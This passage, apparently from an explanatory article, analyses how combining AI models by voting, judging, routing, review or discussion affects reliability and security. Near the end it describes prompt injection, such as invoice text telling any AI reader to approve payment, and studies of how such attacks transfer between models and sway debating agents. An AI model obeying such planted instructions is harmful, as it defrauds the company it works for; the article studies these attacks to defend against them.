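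Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation is convincing for a smaller group of failures, where the text is unclear about which of two methods the program should use to measure an angle. The methods are mathematically equivalent but can disagree in very close cases because of how the program compares numbers. The circle mistake looks more like an ordinary error, since three points either fit inside a circle of a given radius or do not.

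### What voting removed and what it left

Ron and colleagues also tested majority voting with all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and describe their results as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The average number of failures fell by two thirds and the worst case by even more, but the 95th percentile barely changed.

| Per million inputs | One program | Vote of three |
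|---|---|---|
| Average failures | 387 | 131 |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| Worst case | 10,469 | 419 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |

The poor program greatly raises the average number of failures; the other 47 programs average 173. In any vote that included it, the other programs could outvote its unusual errors, so voting did remove the worst risk.

The repeated 419 comes from the circle mistake. The published totals fit an arrangement in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, and two of those 18, including the poor one, also fail on others. Two more programs share 10 failures, and one has failures that no other program shares. This arrangement reproduces the averages, the percentiles and the number of votes without failures. It implies that a program picked at random has the shared mistake 37.5% of the time. A vote of three has the mistake when at least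 two of its members do, which would happen 31% of the time. Without the poor program, voting would lower the average number of failures only from 173 to about 123.

The 11,844 votes that never failed are also weaker evidence for diversity than they seem. In about 10,300 of them, at least two of the three programs never failed on any input, so the vote could not fail either. Flawed programs corrected each other by failing on different inputs, as voting is meant to work, in only the other 1,500 or so. Voting removed rare bad programs but mostly did not correct the mistake that programs shared.

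The 200 tests were unlikely to find that mistake, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million passes 200 random tests 92% of the time. A developer could make better use of the three programs by comparing them on many more inputs before choosing one. On 10,000 random inputs, a program with the mistake and one without it would have a 98.5% chance of disagreeing at least once, though someone would still have to work out which was right. The mistake would then stay hidden mainly when all three programs had it, which happens in 4.7% of groups under the same arrangement.

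These results come from one specification and one program per combination of model and language, so a repeat with new programs could give different counts.

### Programs written by people and by AI

*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compared much larger collections of human and AI programs for three small mathematical tasks. The human programs came from an online programming site and were written before language models were widely used. The researchers had 14 models write programs for the same tasks in C, C++, Java and Pascal. They discarded programs that failed every test and kept one human program per author in each language, which left 15,295 human programs and 17,852 AI programs for the task called 3n+1.

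They measured pairs of programs instead of majority votes, and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed on the same input. This suits a system that can stop safely when two outputs disagree. Their score is the failure rate of the average program divided by the failure rate of the average pair. They removed the least reliable programs step by step to see how the score changes with program quality. The table gives scores for two tasks at a chosen average failure rate, and the last column gives the score that independent failures would produce.

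| Task and average failure rate | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

A pair with one human and one AI program did best on both tasks. The reason is fairly clear for 3n+1, in which the program receives two whole numbers and has to examine every number between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases, people's programs failed about 43% of the time, while those from commercial models failed about 2.5% of the time. The larger number comes first in exactly 3,725 cases, so many programmers had probably assumed that the smaller one would. The commercial models' training data may have included online discussions of this mistake, since Almeida and colleagues accept that it could have included the tasks.

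The high scores can mislead, because a score can be high even if all the faulty programs are identical. Suppose 100 of 10,000 programs have the same fault and the others are perfect. One program in 100 is faulty, but only one random pair in 10,000 consists of two faulty programs, so the score is 100. It is high because the fault is rare. Ron and colleagues' 48 programs would score about 7, because so many of them shared the circle mistake.

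Almeida and colleagues warn that a single remaining fault can inflate the figures once most of the faulty programs are gone. They also reject their most extreme result, a score above 2.9 million for human programs paired with programs from small open models. The small models' programs failed so often and so erratically that their failures rarely coincided with those of the human programs, but nearly all the reliability came from the human program in each pair.

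They are more enthusiastic about mixing programming languages. On 3n+1, at an average failure rate of 5 in 100,000, AI programs in C++ paired with AI programs in Java scored 44,378, compared with 4,790 for AI programs drawn from all languages together. Independent failures would give 20,000, and a higher score means the C++ and Java programs failed together less often than chance would predict. That is possible, but so few faulty programs remain at this failure rate that one fault can decide the score. On Factovisors the same pair of languages scored 349 for AI programs and 817 for human ones.

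The evidence on languages is mixed. Nogueira and colleagues found a modest benefit for contest problems, but there was almost none for the missile programs. A second language should help with faults that arise from the language itself, but do little when the agent has chosen the wrong method. It also leaves fewer usable programs, because models write less common languages badly. For 3n+1, 66% of the AI programs in Pascal were unusable.

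Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, made pairs of AI-written programs fail together less often on two of the three tasks, but fewer of the programs worked at all. It made no difference for pairs of one human-written and one AI-written program. Programmers now commonly work with AI assistance, so new human-written programs may differ less from AI-written ones than these older programs did.

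### Rewritten functions with a proof

An earlier project, *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024), combined AI-written variants with a different kind of check. It aimed to protect software against faults in the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the processor. A compiler fault can make correct source code give wrong results without any warning. Such faults often depend on the exact form of the code, so a differently written version may not trigger them.

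The team had GPT-4o rewrite 30 short functions from widely used C projects, with ten versions of each in C and ten in Go. Of the 600 versions, 455 compiled and passed the projects' own tests. An equivalence checker, a program that tries to prove two pieces of code give the same output for every possible input, confirmed only 170 of them according to the results section, although the introduction gives 234. The checker couldn't handle some of the others, but it also found real errors, including one in a function that had passed its tests but gave a wrong result for a particular pair of large numbers. A second AI system might also have missed that error, which the checker found by reasoning about all inputs at once.

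Galápagos then runs the original and the proven versions together and stops the program if any output differs. In trials, three known compiler faults affected only the original function, so the program stopped instead of continuing with a wrong value. Running two versions took about twice as long as running one.

The proof compares each new version with the original function, so it cannot reveal a mistake in the original. If the original applies an outdated tax rate, every version that passes the proof will apply it too.

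## Combining the answers: voting, selection and discussion

The company has to combine the replicas' answers into one decision, and this step can waste much of the benefit of using different models. In the test of 15 agents with different tools, the group's final answer was wrong on many questions that at least one agent had answered correctly. The table lists the usual methods and the number of model calls each needs to put one question to three replicas.

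| Method | Steps | What can go wrong | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Collect the answers and take the most common one | Weaker members outvote the best one | 3 |
| Weighted vote | Score the members on questions with known answers, then give better members more weight | The weights count near-copies twice or go out of date | 3, plus the scoring |
| Judge | Show the answers to another model, which picks one | The judge makes the same mistakes as the members | 4 |
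| Router | Predict from the question which member will be right, and ask only that one | The question gives little clue | 1, plus the prediction |
| Review | One model answers, another criticises the answer, and the first revises it | The reviewer misses a shared error, or the author gives up a right answer | 3 |
| Discussion | All members answer, read each other's answers and answer again, then vote | Members converge on a wrong answer | 9 for three rounds |
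| Escalation | Accept an answer on which the members agree, and otherwise ask a person | Unanimous mistakes get through | 3, plus the person's time |

### Making the answers comparable

A program can count votes only if it can identify which answers are the same. Three replicas might give the total of an invoice as "600", "€600.00" and "500 plus 20% tax". These are three votes for the same total, but a program that compares the text would count three different answers. Designers therefore specify a format for the answer and have the program extract each answer from the text and convert it to one notation. They also need a rule for answers that the program can't read.

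In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) had their models reply in JSON, a format with labelled fields, so that a program could read the chosen option separately from the reasons for it. Bertalanič and Fortuna used a program that looked first for a labelled final answer and, if it found nothing better, took the last option letter or whole number in the text.

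Mistakes in extracting the models' answers are easy to confuse with mistakes by the models. Chen first graded answers with a program that took the first letter it found as the answer. This misjudged the accuracy of Llama 4 Maverick, a model that writes long answers, by 26 percentage points. The average error across the 15 models was 5 points. In a live vote, such a program would discard correct answers, most often from a model that writes differently from the others, which may be the one the designer added for diversity.

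The program needs a tolerance to compare amounts of money. With a tolerance of two cents, 599.98 matches 600.00 and 600.00 matches 600.02, but 599.98 doesn't match 600.02. Whether the program finds a majority of three can therefore depend on which answer it compares with the others.

Voting on free text is harder still. Another model can decide whether two texts mean the same thing, but every vote then depends on that model. Manrique and colleagues graded some of their legal essays by splitting an expert's answer into separate ideas and checking each essay for them. A designer could similarly split the replicas' answers into claims and vote on each claim, but the results may contradict each other. Suppose one replica accepts an invoice's prices and rejects its quantities, another does the reverse, and a third accepts both. The prices and the quantities each get a majority, but two of the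 three replicas would refuse to pay the invoice.

### Why a vote can do worse than its best member

Suppose replica A is wrong on 5% of invoices, and B and C are each wrong on 20%, with independent errors. If the three take a majority vote on a yes-or-no question about each invoice, the result differs from A's answer only when B and C both disagree with A. They correct A on 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2% of invoices and overrule a right answer on 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.8%. The vote is right on 94.4% of invoices, compared with 95% for A alone. To match A's accuracy, B and C would each have to be right about 81% of the time.

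Shared errors between the weaker members make this much worse. If B's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with C's, and neither's are correlated with A's, B and C are both wrong on 12% of invoices and the vote's accuracy falls to about 87%.

A weighted vote reduces the problem. If errors are independent and the question is yes-or-no, the best weight for a member with accuracy p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A gets a weight of 2.94, and B and C get 1.39 each. B and C together have 2.77, which is too little to outvote A, so the weighted vote always returns A's answer. If there are four members like B instead of two, A is outvoted only when all four disagree with it. The weighted vote of these five members is right 96.9% of the time, compared with 96.5% for an unweighted vote.

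Setting these weights requires questions with known answers. The weights also ignore correlation, so two near-copies together receive twice the weight they should. A designer can instead learn weights from how the members err together, but this takes more questions, as Turkmen and colleagues found with their larger groups.

Chen compared the unweighted vote with the best single member in all 455 groups of three that can be formed from 15 models. On average, the vote scored 10 points below the best member on the harder multiple-choice set and 2 points below on the easier mix. The vote still scored lower on average whichever model Chen left out. Groups with less correlated errors seemed to do somewhat better. When ρ was 0.1 lower, the result was about 1.3 points higher, but the 95% interval runs from 0.7 points lower to 3.4 points higher.

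The 10-point loss may not apply to a carefully chosen group, because the 15 models ranged from Claude Opus 4.8 to small, cheap models such as GPT-5 nano, and many of the 455 groups combined one strong model with two weak ones. When Chen matched the members for accuracy, mixing models gave a modest gain on the harder set. A designer who can't match the members should compare the group's vote with the best single model before using the vote.

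### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique and colleagues found a similar loss on questions from legal experts and law students. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions on Colombian law without web access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, and the weakest, Command R, 57.7%. A majority vote of all 15 models answered 84.3% correctly, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

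They attribute the result to shared errors. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The study does not compare this with chance, which would be at least 33% for two models choosing among three wrong options.

The published accuracies can be used to test that explanation. If the 15 models kept those accuracies but made independent errors, at least eight of them would, by calculation, be right on about 98% of questions. Unequal accuracy alone therefore cannot explain why the vote scored below the best model's 90.5%. Shared errors alone cannot explain it either. The vote beat the models' average of 74.6% by almost 10 points, which would have put it ahead of every model if all had been equally accurate. Because their accuracies differed, it would have ranked fifth among the 15. Shared errors limited the gain from voting, which was too small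 to close the 16-point gap between the average model and the best one.

Using less similar models could reduce shared errors, while dropping the weakest models or giving their votes less weight could reduce the loss from unequal accuracy. Each of the four best models answered more than 85% of the questions correctly, but the study reports only the vote of all 15. Its conclusion that no unsupervised way of combining the answers could recover the right ones goes beyond its evidence, because the study tested only one method.

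The vote was wrong on about 48 of the 305 questions, but every model was wrong on only five. The wording or content of the questions may partly explain those five. In two, the right option was something like "both" or "none of the above", which the models tended to avoid. Another concerned a document that the models hadn't received, and the researchers classed the remaining two as ambiguous or a matter of contested doctrine. On a further 22 questions, between one and three models were right, too few for a majority vote to succeed.

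### Choosing an answer with a judge or a router

A judge reads the answers and picks one, so it can in principle pick the right answer even when most of the models are wrong. In the earlier test on 1,000 invoices, model A was wrong on 80, model C on 120, and both on 25. They disagreed on 150 invoices, and A was right on 95 of these. Always choosing A's answer would be right in 63% of the disagreements, so a judge helps only if it does better. A judge that is right in 90% of them would reduce total mistakes to 40, half as many as A makes alone.

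How well a model can judge answers depends on the task. It can easily check an invoice total with a calculator, but to check a disputed fact it has to know the fact. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges marked wrong answers as correct when they made the same mistakes themselves, which suggests that a judge will do worst on the questions where the group most needs help.

A router chooses a model before any model has answered, so the company pays for only one answer. Chen tested four routers on the easier mix. The best single model was right on 92.3% of those questions and at least one model was right on 96.7%, so a perfect router would have gained 4.4 points. On new questions, a simple statistical router that used the words and subject of the question was right on 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. It captured about 9% of the possible gain, but the interval around that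 estimate included a loss.

More elaborate routers did no better. One that predicted separately whether each model would be right lost a little accuracy, and another that predicted the best model lost more than a perfect router could have gained. Chen also had GPT-5 mini choose a model for each question, using a short description of every model's strengths. It always chose the model with the best overall record, so it gained nothing.

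Chen concludes that when strong models disagree, the wording of the question gives little indication of which one is right. A few hundred questions is also a small set for training a router, although GPT-5 mini needed no training. Chen reports that routing lowered the score on the harder set, where a perfect choice of model would have gained 12 points. The easier set mixed mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, so having separate kinds of task was not enough to make routing worthwhile. A router might still help a company whose models have clearly different weaknesses, for instance if one fails mostly on poor scans and another mostly on foreign currencies.

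### One model reviewing another's work

In a review, a second model criticises one answer instead of choosing among several. The model that wrote the answer then revises it, or a program accepts or rejects it. Review suits long work such as contracts or software, where voting wouldn't work because two independent versions would rarely match.

A review can make answers worse if the author gives in to a mistaken objection. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derives a break-even point for rounds of discussion that applies equally well to a review. Let u be the chance that a wrong answer becomes right and v the chance that a right answer becomes wrong. The round raises accuracy only if the author's initial accuracy is below

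u / (u + v).

If a review corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong, it raises accuracy only when the model that wrote the answers is right less than about 86% of the time. A model that starts at 80% accuracy improves to 82%, and one that starts at 90% falls to 88.5%. The same reviewer may therefore help a weak model and harm a stronger one.

A reliable check on the revisions raises the break-even point. If a test suite accepts 90% of the changes that correct an answer but only 10% of the changes that spoil one, the effective correction rate is 27% and the effective spoiling rate is 0.5%. The review then helps any author with an initial accuracy below about 98%.

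A reviewing model from another developer may find errors that a copy of the answering model would accept. The designer can also have the reviewer work out its own answer before reading the other model's, which leaves a record of whether the two disagreed at the start.

### Discussion in rounds

In a discussion, each agent first answers alone. In each later round, it reads the others' latest answers and keeps or changes its own. A vote on the final answers then decides the result. Agents can correct each other's mistakes this way, but an agent that adopts another's answer is no longer a separate source of evidence.

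Bertalanič and Fortuna measured the effect with groups of up to 30 agents. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading every other agent's answer. In some comparison groups, agents reread only their own previous answers, and in others they received answers to unrelated questions. The main tests used MMLU-Hard, a set of 724 difficult multiple-choice questions, and GSM-Hard, a set of 1,017 arithmetic word problems.

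They count the variety of answers as an effective number of agents, which is 1 if all agents give the same answer, 2 if they split evenly between two answers, and N if all N answers differ. Let the correlation between answers in a group of N be c × N^(−b), where c and b are constants estimated from the data. The formula for the effective number then becomes

N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−b)).

If b is 0, the correlation stays at c however large the group is, and the effective number cannot exceed 1/c. If b is between 0 and 1, the correlation falls as the group grows, and the effective number keeps rising, though more and more slowly. This relationship is called a scaling law and is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that people pull less hard on a rope when they pull in a group.

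On MMLU-Hard, 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B that discussed their answers had an effective number of 1.12, hardly more than a single copy. The copies already agreed almost completely before the discussion began, so the discussion did not cause the low number. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, their agreement was 0.97 in the first round and 0.94 in the last.

The effect of discussion is clearer on the arithmetic problems, where agreement started at 0.51. It rose to 0.78 among agents that read each other's answers and fell to 0.42 among agents that reread their own. The effective number for 30 agents was 1.8 with discussion and about 6 without it. The rise took two rounds, so each round removed about a third of the remaining disagreement, if that fraction is the same in every round, as the theory assumes.

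Showing each agent fewer of the others' answers slows this down but does not prevent it. In the theory, agreement depends on the number of other agents each agent reads multiplied by the number of rounds. The measurements roughly matched this. In groups of ten, reading one other agent for six rounds and reading two for three rounds both produced agreement between 0.56 and 0.61.

Accuracy on the arithmetic problems rose from about 10% to 26% with discussion, but agents that reread only their own answers reached 28%. The difference between discussing and working alone was within two points on all three tasks in the study, so the gain seems to come from having another try. Part of it may also come from the prompt, which told agents to write the answer before the reasoning, an awkward order for arithmetic. The agents also saw at most 120 tokens of each other agent's answer (a token is a unit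 of text, often a short word or part of one), which left little room for a persuasive argument.

### When different models discuss

Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that, of the measures they tested, only using different model families raises the ceiling. Their mixed groups had equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents. On MMLU-Hard, the estimated ceiling was 1.86 for the mixed groups and 1.18 for the Qwen copies.

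The observed effective numbers are less favourable. The table shows them for groups of 30 after discussion, with the GPQA science questions as the third task.

| Group of 30 agents | MMLU-Hard | GSM-Hard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B only | 1.12 | 1.79 | 1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B only | 1.21 | 1.94 | 1.21 |
| Ministral-8B only | 1.39 | 2.45 | 1.56 |
| All three models | 1.34 | 2.25 | 1.27 |
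| Qwen2.5-32B only | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.03 |

Bertalanič and Fortuna compare the mixed groups with the Qwen copies, which gave less varied answers. But the Ministral copies gave more varied answers than the mixed groups on all three tasks. The results do not rest on exactly the same questions, so small differences may mean little. Still, mixing models did not stop the groups from converging. Average agreement ended up at 0.76 between agents from different families, close to the 0.82 between agents from the same family.

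The estimated ceilings are also less reliable for mixed groups. When the researchers fitted the formula to small groups and used it to predict larger ones, the average error was 5% to 12% for the three small models and 27% for the mixed groups. A designer can use a pilot with two to five copies to estimate what 30 copies would add, but should test a mixed group at its full size.

Most of these models were small by current standards, and it is uncertain how well the results apply to the strongest ones. Larger models agreed even more. Copies of Qwen2.5-32B and of Gemini Flash-Lite, a commercial model, had effective numbers close to 1. But much of that agreement may be harmless, since accurate agents often give the same correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers tested only alone, was right on 97% of a sample from MMLU-Hard, which left little for a group to disagree about. The researchers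 did not test discussion among several of the strongest models from different developers, or among agents that could consult different tools. Mixed groups might gain more in those cases.

### Discussion or more independent answers

A discussion among five agents over three rounds takes 15 model calls, so a fair test compares it with other uses of the same computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies of multi-agent systems. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer from one model. In 53 of these, the multi-agent system was no longer ahead when the single model could also answer several times, with a vote among its answers. Many of those 53 original leads were small enough to be due to chance.

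One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, covers 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a vote among five agents' first answers was right 74.7% of the time. When the same five agents then discussed the question, their accuracy fell to 71.5%. Discussion therefore looks like a gain of 4.5 points when compared with a single answer, even though it was about 3 points less accurate than voting straight away.

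Across all the comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average. The gap was 1.2 points where the original researchers had matched a resource such as reasoning tokens. Six of the nine studies set out to examine multi-agent systems sceptically, so these averages are not estimates of how often such systems help in general.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five copies that discussed for three rounds answered 56.7% correctly, while independent samples with a vote reached an estimated 58.1% using the same number of tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points worse to 3.5 points better for discussion, which rules out a large advantage for discussion but not a small one. A two-layer version of mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points lower than independent samples.

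In theory, discussion among copies of the same model should add little. If all agents receive the same question and documents, their messages cannot contain new evidence about the answer. Reading the messages may still help an agent find something it missed, but a second attempt may do the same. The argument is weaker for models from different developers. If only one model's training data includes a new tax rate, for example, that model can supply a fact the other could not have worked out.

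Agents have to share such knowledge for it to help, and in a further experiment they mostly did not. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six others that favoured the right one. All five agents mentioned both of their extra criteria in only 6% of cases. Discussion led to the right choice in 18.2% of 200 cases, compared with 7.7% for a vote without discussion and 25% for random guessing. A single agent that received all the criteria at once was right in 92.5% of cases and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the discussion.

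If replicas consult different documents, a designer may do better to give all the documents to one model than to have the replicas discuss their answers. But a false document then also reaches the model that decides.

### Tokens and waiting time

The amount of text in a discussion grows quickly with the number of agents. If five agents each write 800 tokens in each of three rounds, they write 12,000 tokens. In the second and third rounds, each agent also reads the latest answers of the other four, for a total of 2 × 5 × 4 × 800 = 32,000 tokens read. With ten agents, the writing doubles to 24,000 tokens, but the reading grows to 144,000.

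Sajjadi Mohammadabadi converts this into a number of independent answers that would use the same number of tokens. With K agents, T rounds, and r as the share of an independent answer's tokens that the model writes itself, the number is

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r.

If the question and instructions take 400 tokens and the answer 800, r is two thirds, and the five-agent discussion uses as many tokens as about 42 independent answers, compared with five for a simple vote among the agents' first answers. If each agent rereads all earlier rounds instead of only the last one, the discussion's total rises from 42 to 65.

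The agents produce those first answers anyway, so a designer can check with little extra computation whether the later rounds are worthwhile. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, stopping after the first round and voting would have used 78% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, a difference well within the margin of error. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that discussion used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective agent as having agents revise alone, with no significant gain in accuracy.

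Discussion also takes longer, because no agent can start a round until all of them have finished the previous one. If each of five agents meets a deadline 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five meet it 77% of the time, and all five meet it in three successive rounds 46% of the time. Delays affect a vote less, because three matching answers out of five decide it. At least three answers arrive on time in 99.9% of cases, though they may not agree. These figures are too optimistic if the agents share a provider that slows down for all of them at once.

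A program can limit the wait by dropping late answers, but this changes which models' votes are counted. If the slowest model is also the most accurate, its vote will be missing most often, and possibly on the hardest questions, which take longest.

### Asking a person when the replicas disagree

If a company sends only disagreements to a clerk, the mistakes that remain are those on which all members gave the same wrong answer.

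Having a person settle disagreements can be only slightly more accurate than taking a vote. In the earlier example, three replicas with shared failures are each wrong on 10% of invoices and disagree on about 14%. If the clerk settles all of these disagreements correctly, the error rate is 5.0%, compared with 5.8% for a simple majority vote, because the vote would have settled most of them correctly too. Larger groups also disagree more often. In the Colombian study, the 15 models split between right and wrong answers on 205 of 305 questions, so a lawyer who checked every disagreement would have had to read at least two thirds of the questions.

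Disagreement is still a useful sign of which answers to check. Chen had GPT-5 nano answer each question five times and used the agreement among the five answers as a measure of confidence. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time. Sending the low-confidence questions to Claude Opus 4.8 gave accuracy 11.4 points higher than sending it random questions for the same budget. When Chen added noise until the confidence measure was nearly useless, the advantage shrank to about one point. A person could replace the stronger model.

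Discussion weakens this signal because it turns some disagreements into unanimous mistakes. In the experiment on MMLU-Pro, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that five agents were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions after discussion, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that 30 agents were unanimous and wrong on 26% of the arithmetic problems after discussion, and on 3% when they revised alone. If only disagreement between the final answers sends a case to a clerk, the clerk will never receive these cases. A company that uses discussion should therefore save each replica's first answer and use those answers to decide whether to involve a person.

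## Attacks, outages and shared services that reach every member

So far a failure has meant a wrong answer given by mistake. A company that sends its invoices to three AI providers also has to consider that an attacker might take over a provider, the invoices might leak, or a provider might go offline. Adding a second and third provider can reduce one of these risks and increase another.

### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

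Security engineers distinguish three things to protect. Integrity means nobody has tampered with the decision, confidentiality means only authorised people see the data, and availability means the service responds when someone needs it.

Suppose a company sends every invoice to three providers and acts on the majority decision, and an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each provider in a given year, independently of the others. The attacker must compromise at least two providers to corrupt a majority decision, and the probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Compromising any one provider is enough to leak the invoices, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.99³, or about 2.97%. Compared with using a single provider, the company has cut the risk of corrupted decisions to about a thirtieth and roughly tripled the risk of a leak.

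Availability depends on how many answers the company needs. Suppose it uses three providers, and each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, independently of the others. If the company needs only one answer, it will be unable to work for about 32 seconds a year. That rises to 2.6 hours if it needs two answers, and to 260 hours if it needs all three.

These figures change when the providers have something in common. In the table, each provider still has a 1% risk, but part of that risk may come from a service that all three use.

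| Providers affected at once | What fails | No shared risk | A tenth of the risk shared | All of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | Confidentiality of data sent to all three, or a service that needs all three answers | 2.97% | 2.78% | 1% |
| At least two | A majority decision | 0.03% | 0.12% | 1% |
| All three | A service that needs only one answer | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 1% |

A small shared part makes losing all three providers about a thousand times as likely, but slightly lowers the risk of a leak. A company that worries mainly about outages should therefore start by looking for services that its providers share. If it worries more about leaks, it would do better to use fewer providers, or to remove names and account numbers from the data it sends them.

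The 0.03% also understates what an attacker can do through a single provider. Suppose an attacker makes one of the three invoice checkers always wrong, while the other two still err independently on 10% of invoices each. The vote is then wrong whenever either of those two errs, which happens on 19% of invoices. The error rate would be 2.8% without the attack and 10% with one uncompromised checker alone.

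### Hostile inputs that work on several models

Without breaking into any provider, a dishonest supplier could put text in an invoice that tells any AI system reading it to approve the payment. Researchers call this prompt injection. All three checkers read the same invoice, so the value of mixing models depends on whether text that works on one also works on the others.

The error correlation on ordinary invoices is a poor guide to how often members will fail together under attack, because it averages over the inputs that arise in normal use. An attacker looks for the inputs on which most members fail and sends only those. Eckhardt and Lee's θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen member fails on input x, may be close to 1 on some hostile inputs even if it is tiny on nearly all genuine ones.

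*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) took the tasks on which an injection succeeded against one web-browsing model and measured how often it also succeeded against another. Injections that worked on GPT-5 worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, and the highest rate was 90%, for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1, which was less robust, transferred only 39.1% of the time. The injections that beat the strongest model were roughly a subset of those that beat weaker ones.

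This pattern weakens a majority vote. Suppose three models fall for 10%, 25% and 40% of hostile inputs, and each weaker model falls for everything that works on a stronger one. At least two models then fall for an input exactly when the middle one does, so attacks on the vote succeed 25% of the time, compared with 14.5% if the models failed independently. The strongest model alone would do better than either, at 10%. Paying only when all three models approve would lower the rate to 1% if failures were independent, but here it stays at 10%.

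A transfer rate shows dependence between two models only if it exceeds the target's usual failure rate, because a weak model fails on many inputs anyway. In the example, the weakest model would accept 40% of the inputs that worked on the strongest even if the two failed independently.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analyses a large public competition to attack AI agents, found a similar asymmetry. Attacks that beat robust models tended to work on several others too. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, also had similar weaknesses. This gives some support for using models from different developers, though the robustness of each model seems to matter at least as much.

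A later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), tested hostile text hidden in material that agents retrieve. Participants could switch freely between anonymous models and adapt a strategy that had worked on one for use on the next. According to the paper, this may inflate its estimates of how well attacks transfer between models. A few skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the results, although most models faced between 130 and 160 participants each.

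The possible inflation matters if an attacker prepares a text for one model and sends it unchanged, because that attacker would succeed less often than the competition results suggest. It matters less if the attacker knows which three models a company uses, because they can usually buy access to all three and adapt the text to each, much as the participants did.

### Mixed groups and copies under attack

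There is less evidence on whole groups than on pairs of models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested committees of five to seven different models against an attack that adapts to its target. The attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model and the most vulnerable in the test. The committees lowered that rate by 47 to 55 percentage points, to about 19–27%.

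Gemma is an easy baseline to beat. Against GPT-4 and Claude 3, the same attack succeeded 42.9% to 45.7% of the time, so the committees' advantage over those models was roughly 16 to 27 points. That is still a large gain, but the models are old. Attacks transferred between the open models 50.5% to 62.6% of the time, and the study concludes that keeping a model's design secret is not a sound defence. The study did not measure how a mixed committee compares with one drawn from a single family, which is the comparison a designer most needs. Preliminary observations suggest that single-family committees gain less because their errors are correlated.

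Theory favours mixing models when their failures under attack are weakly correlated. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) considers models that perform about equally well on the same data but rely on different logic. If a hostile input fools each model independently, with a low enough probability, the chance that it fools a majority falls exponentially as the group grows. The paper also derives bounds for correlated models, but these protect the group only if the correlation under attack is low, which was not the case for the nested pattern in the web-agent test.

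The effect of an attack on one member also depends on how the members are connected. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) combined several vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers, inside one model. The combination was only about as robust as its weakest encoder, including under stronger attacks. A single language model received the output of all the encoders, so a disturbance in any one of them could reach the answer, whereas in a vote the other members can outnumber one that is deceived.

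A discussion between replicas has a similar weakness, since each member's text reaches the others. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) compared groups of three copies of a model with groups in which a different model replaced one copy. When the replacement was honest, the mixed groups did better than the copies in all three settings, though the advantage lasted least well among very small models. When the replacement was hostile, the damage appeared to come from having a member committed to a wrong answer, and the quality of its arguments made little difference. A designer who expects attacks therefore has a reason to collect independent votes, so that a compromised member controls only its own vote.

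### Services that different developers share

Models from different developers can depend on the same services, some chosen by the developers and some by the customer.

| Shared part | How the replicas come to share it | What one fault can do to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | One cloud company sells models from several developers | Stop every answer |
| Content network | Several developers put their websites behind it | Stop every answer |
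| Gateway | The customer sends all requests through one program | Stop or change every answer, and leak the data and access keys |
| Software package | Several harnesses install it | Leak keys, or change what the harness does |
| Retrieved page | The replicas search the same web | Mislead every replica that trusts the page |

The last row covers both hostile instructions and honest errors, such as the false ranking that misled two chatbots. The content network and the gateway have each had a well-documented failure recently.

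On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, whose network serves about 20% of the world's websites, affected OpenAI's ChatGPT and its video app Sora. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude had problems too. Anyone who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT may have lost both at once. These reports concern the public apps, so a company whose software calls the models directly would need to check whether its connection also runs through Cloudflare.

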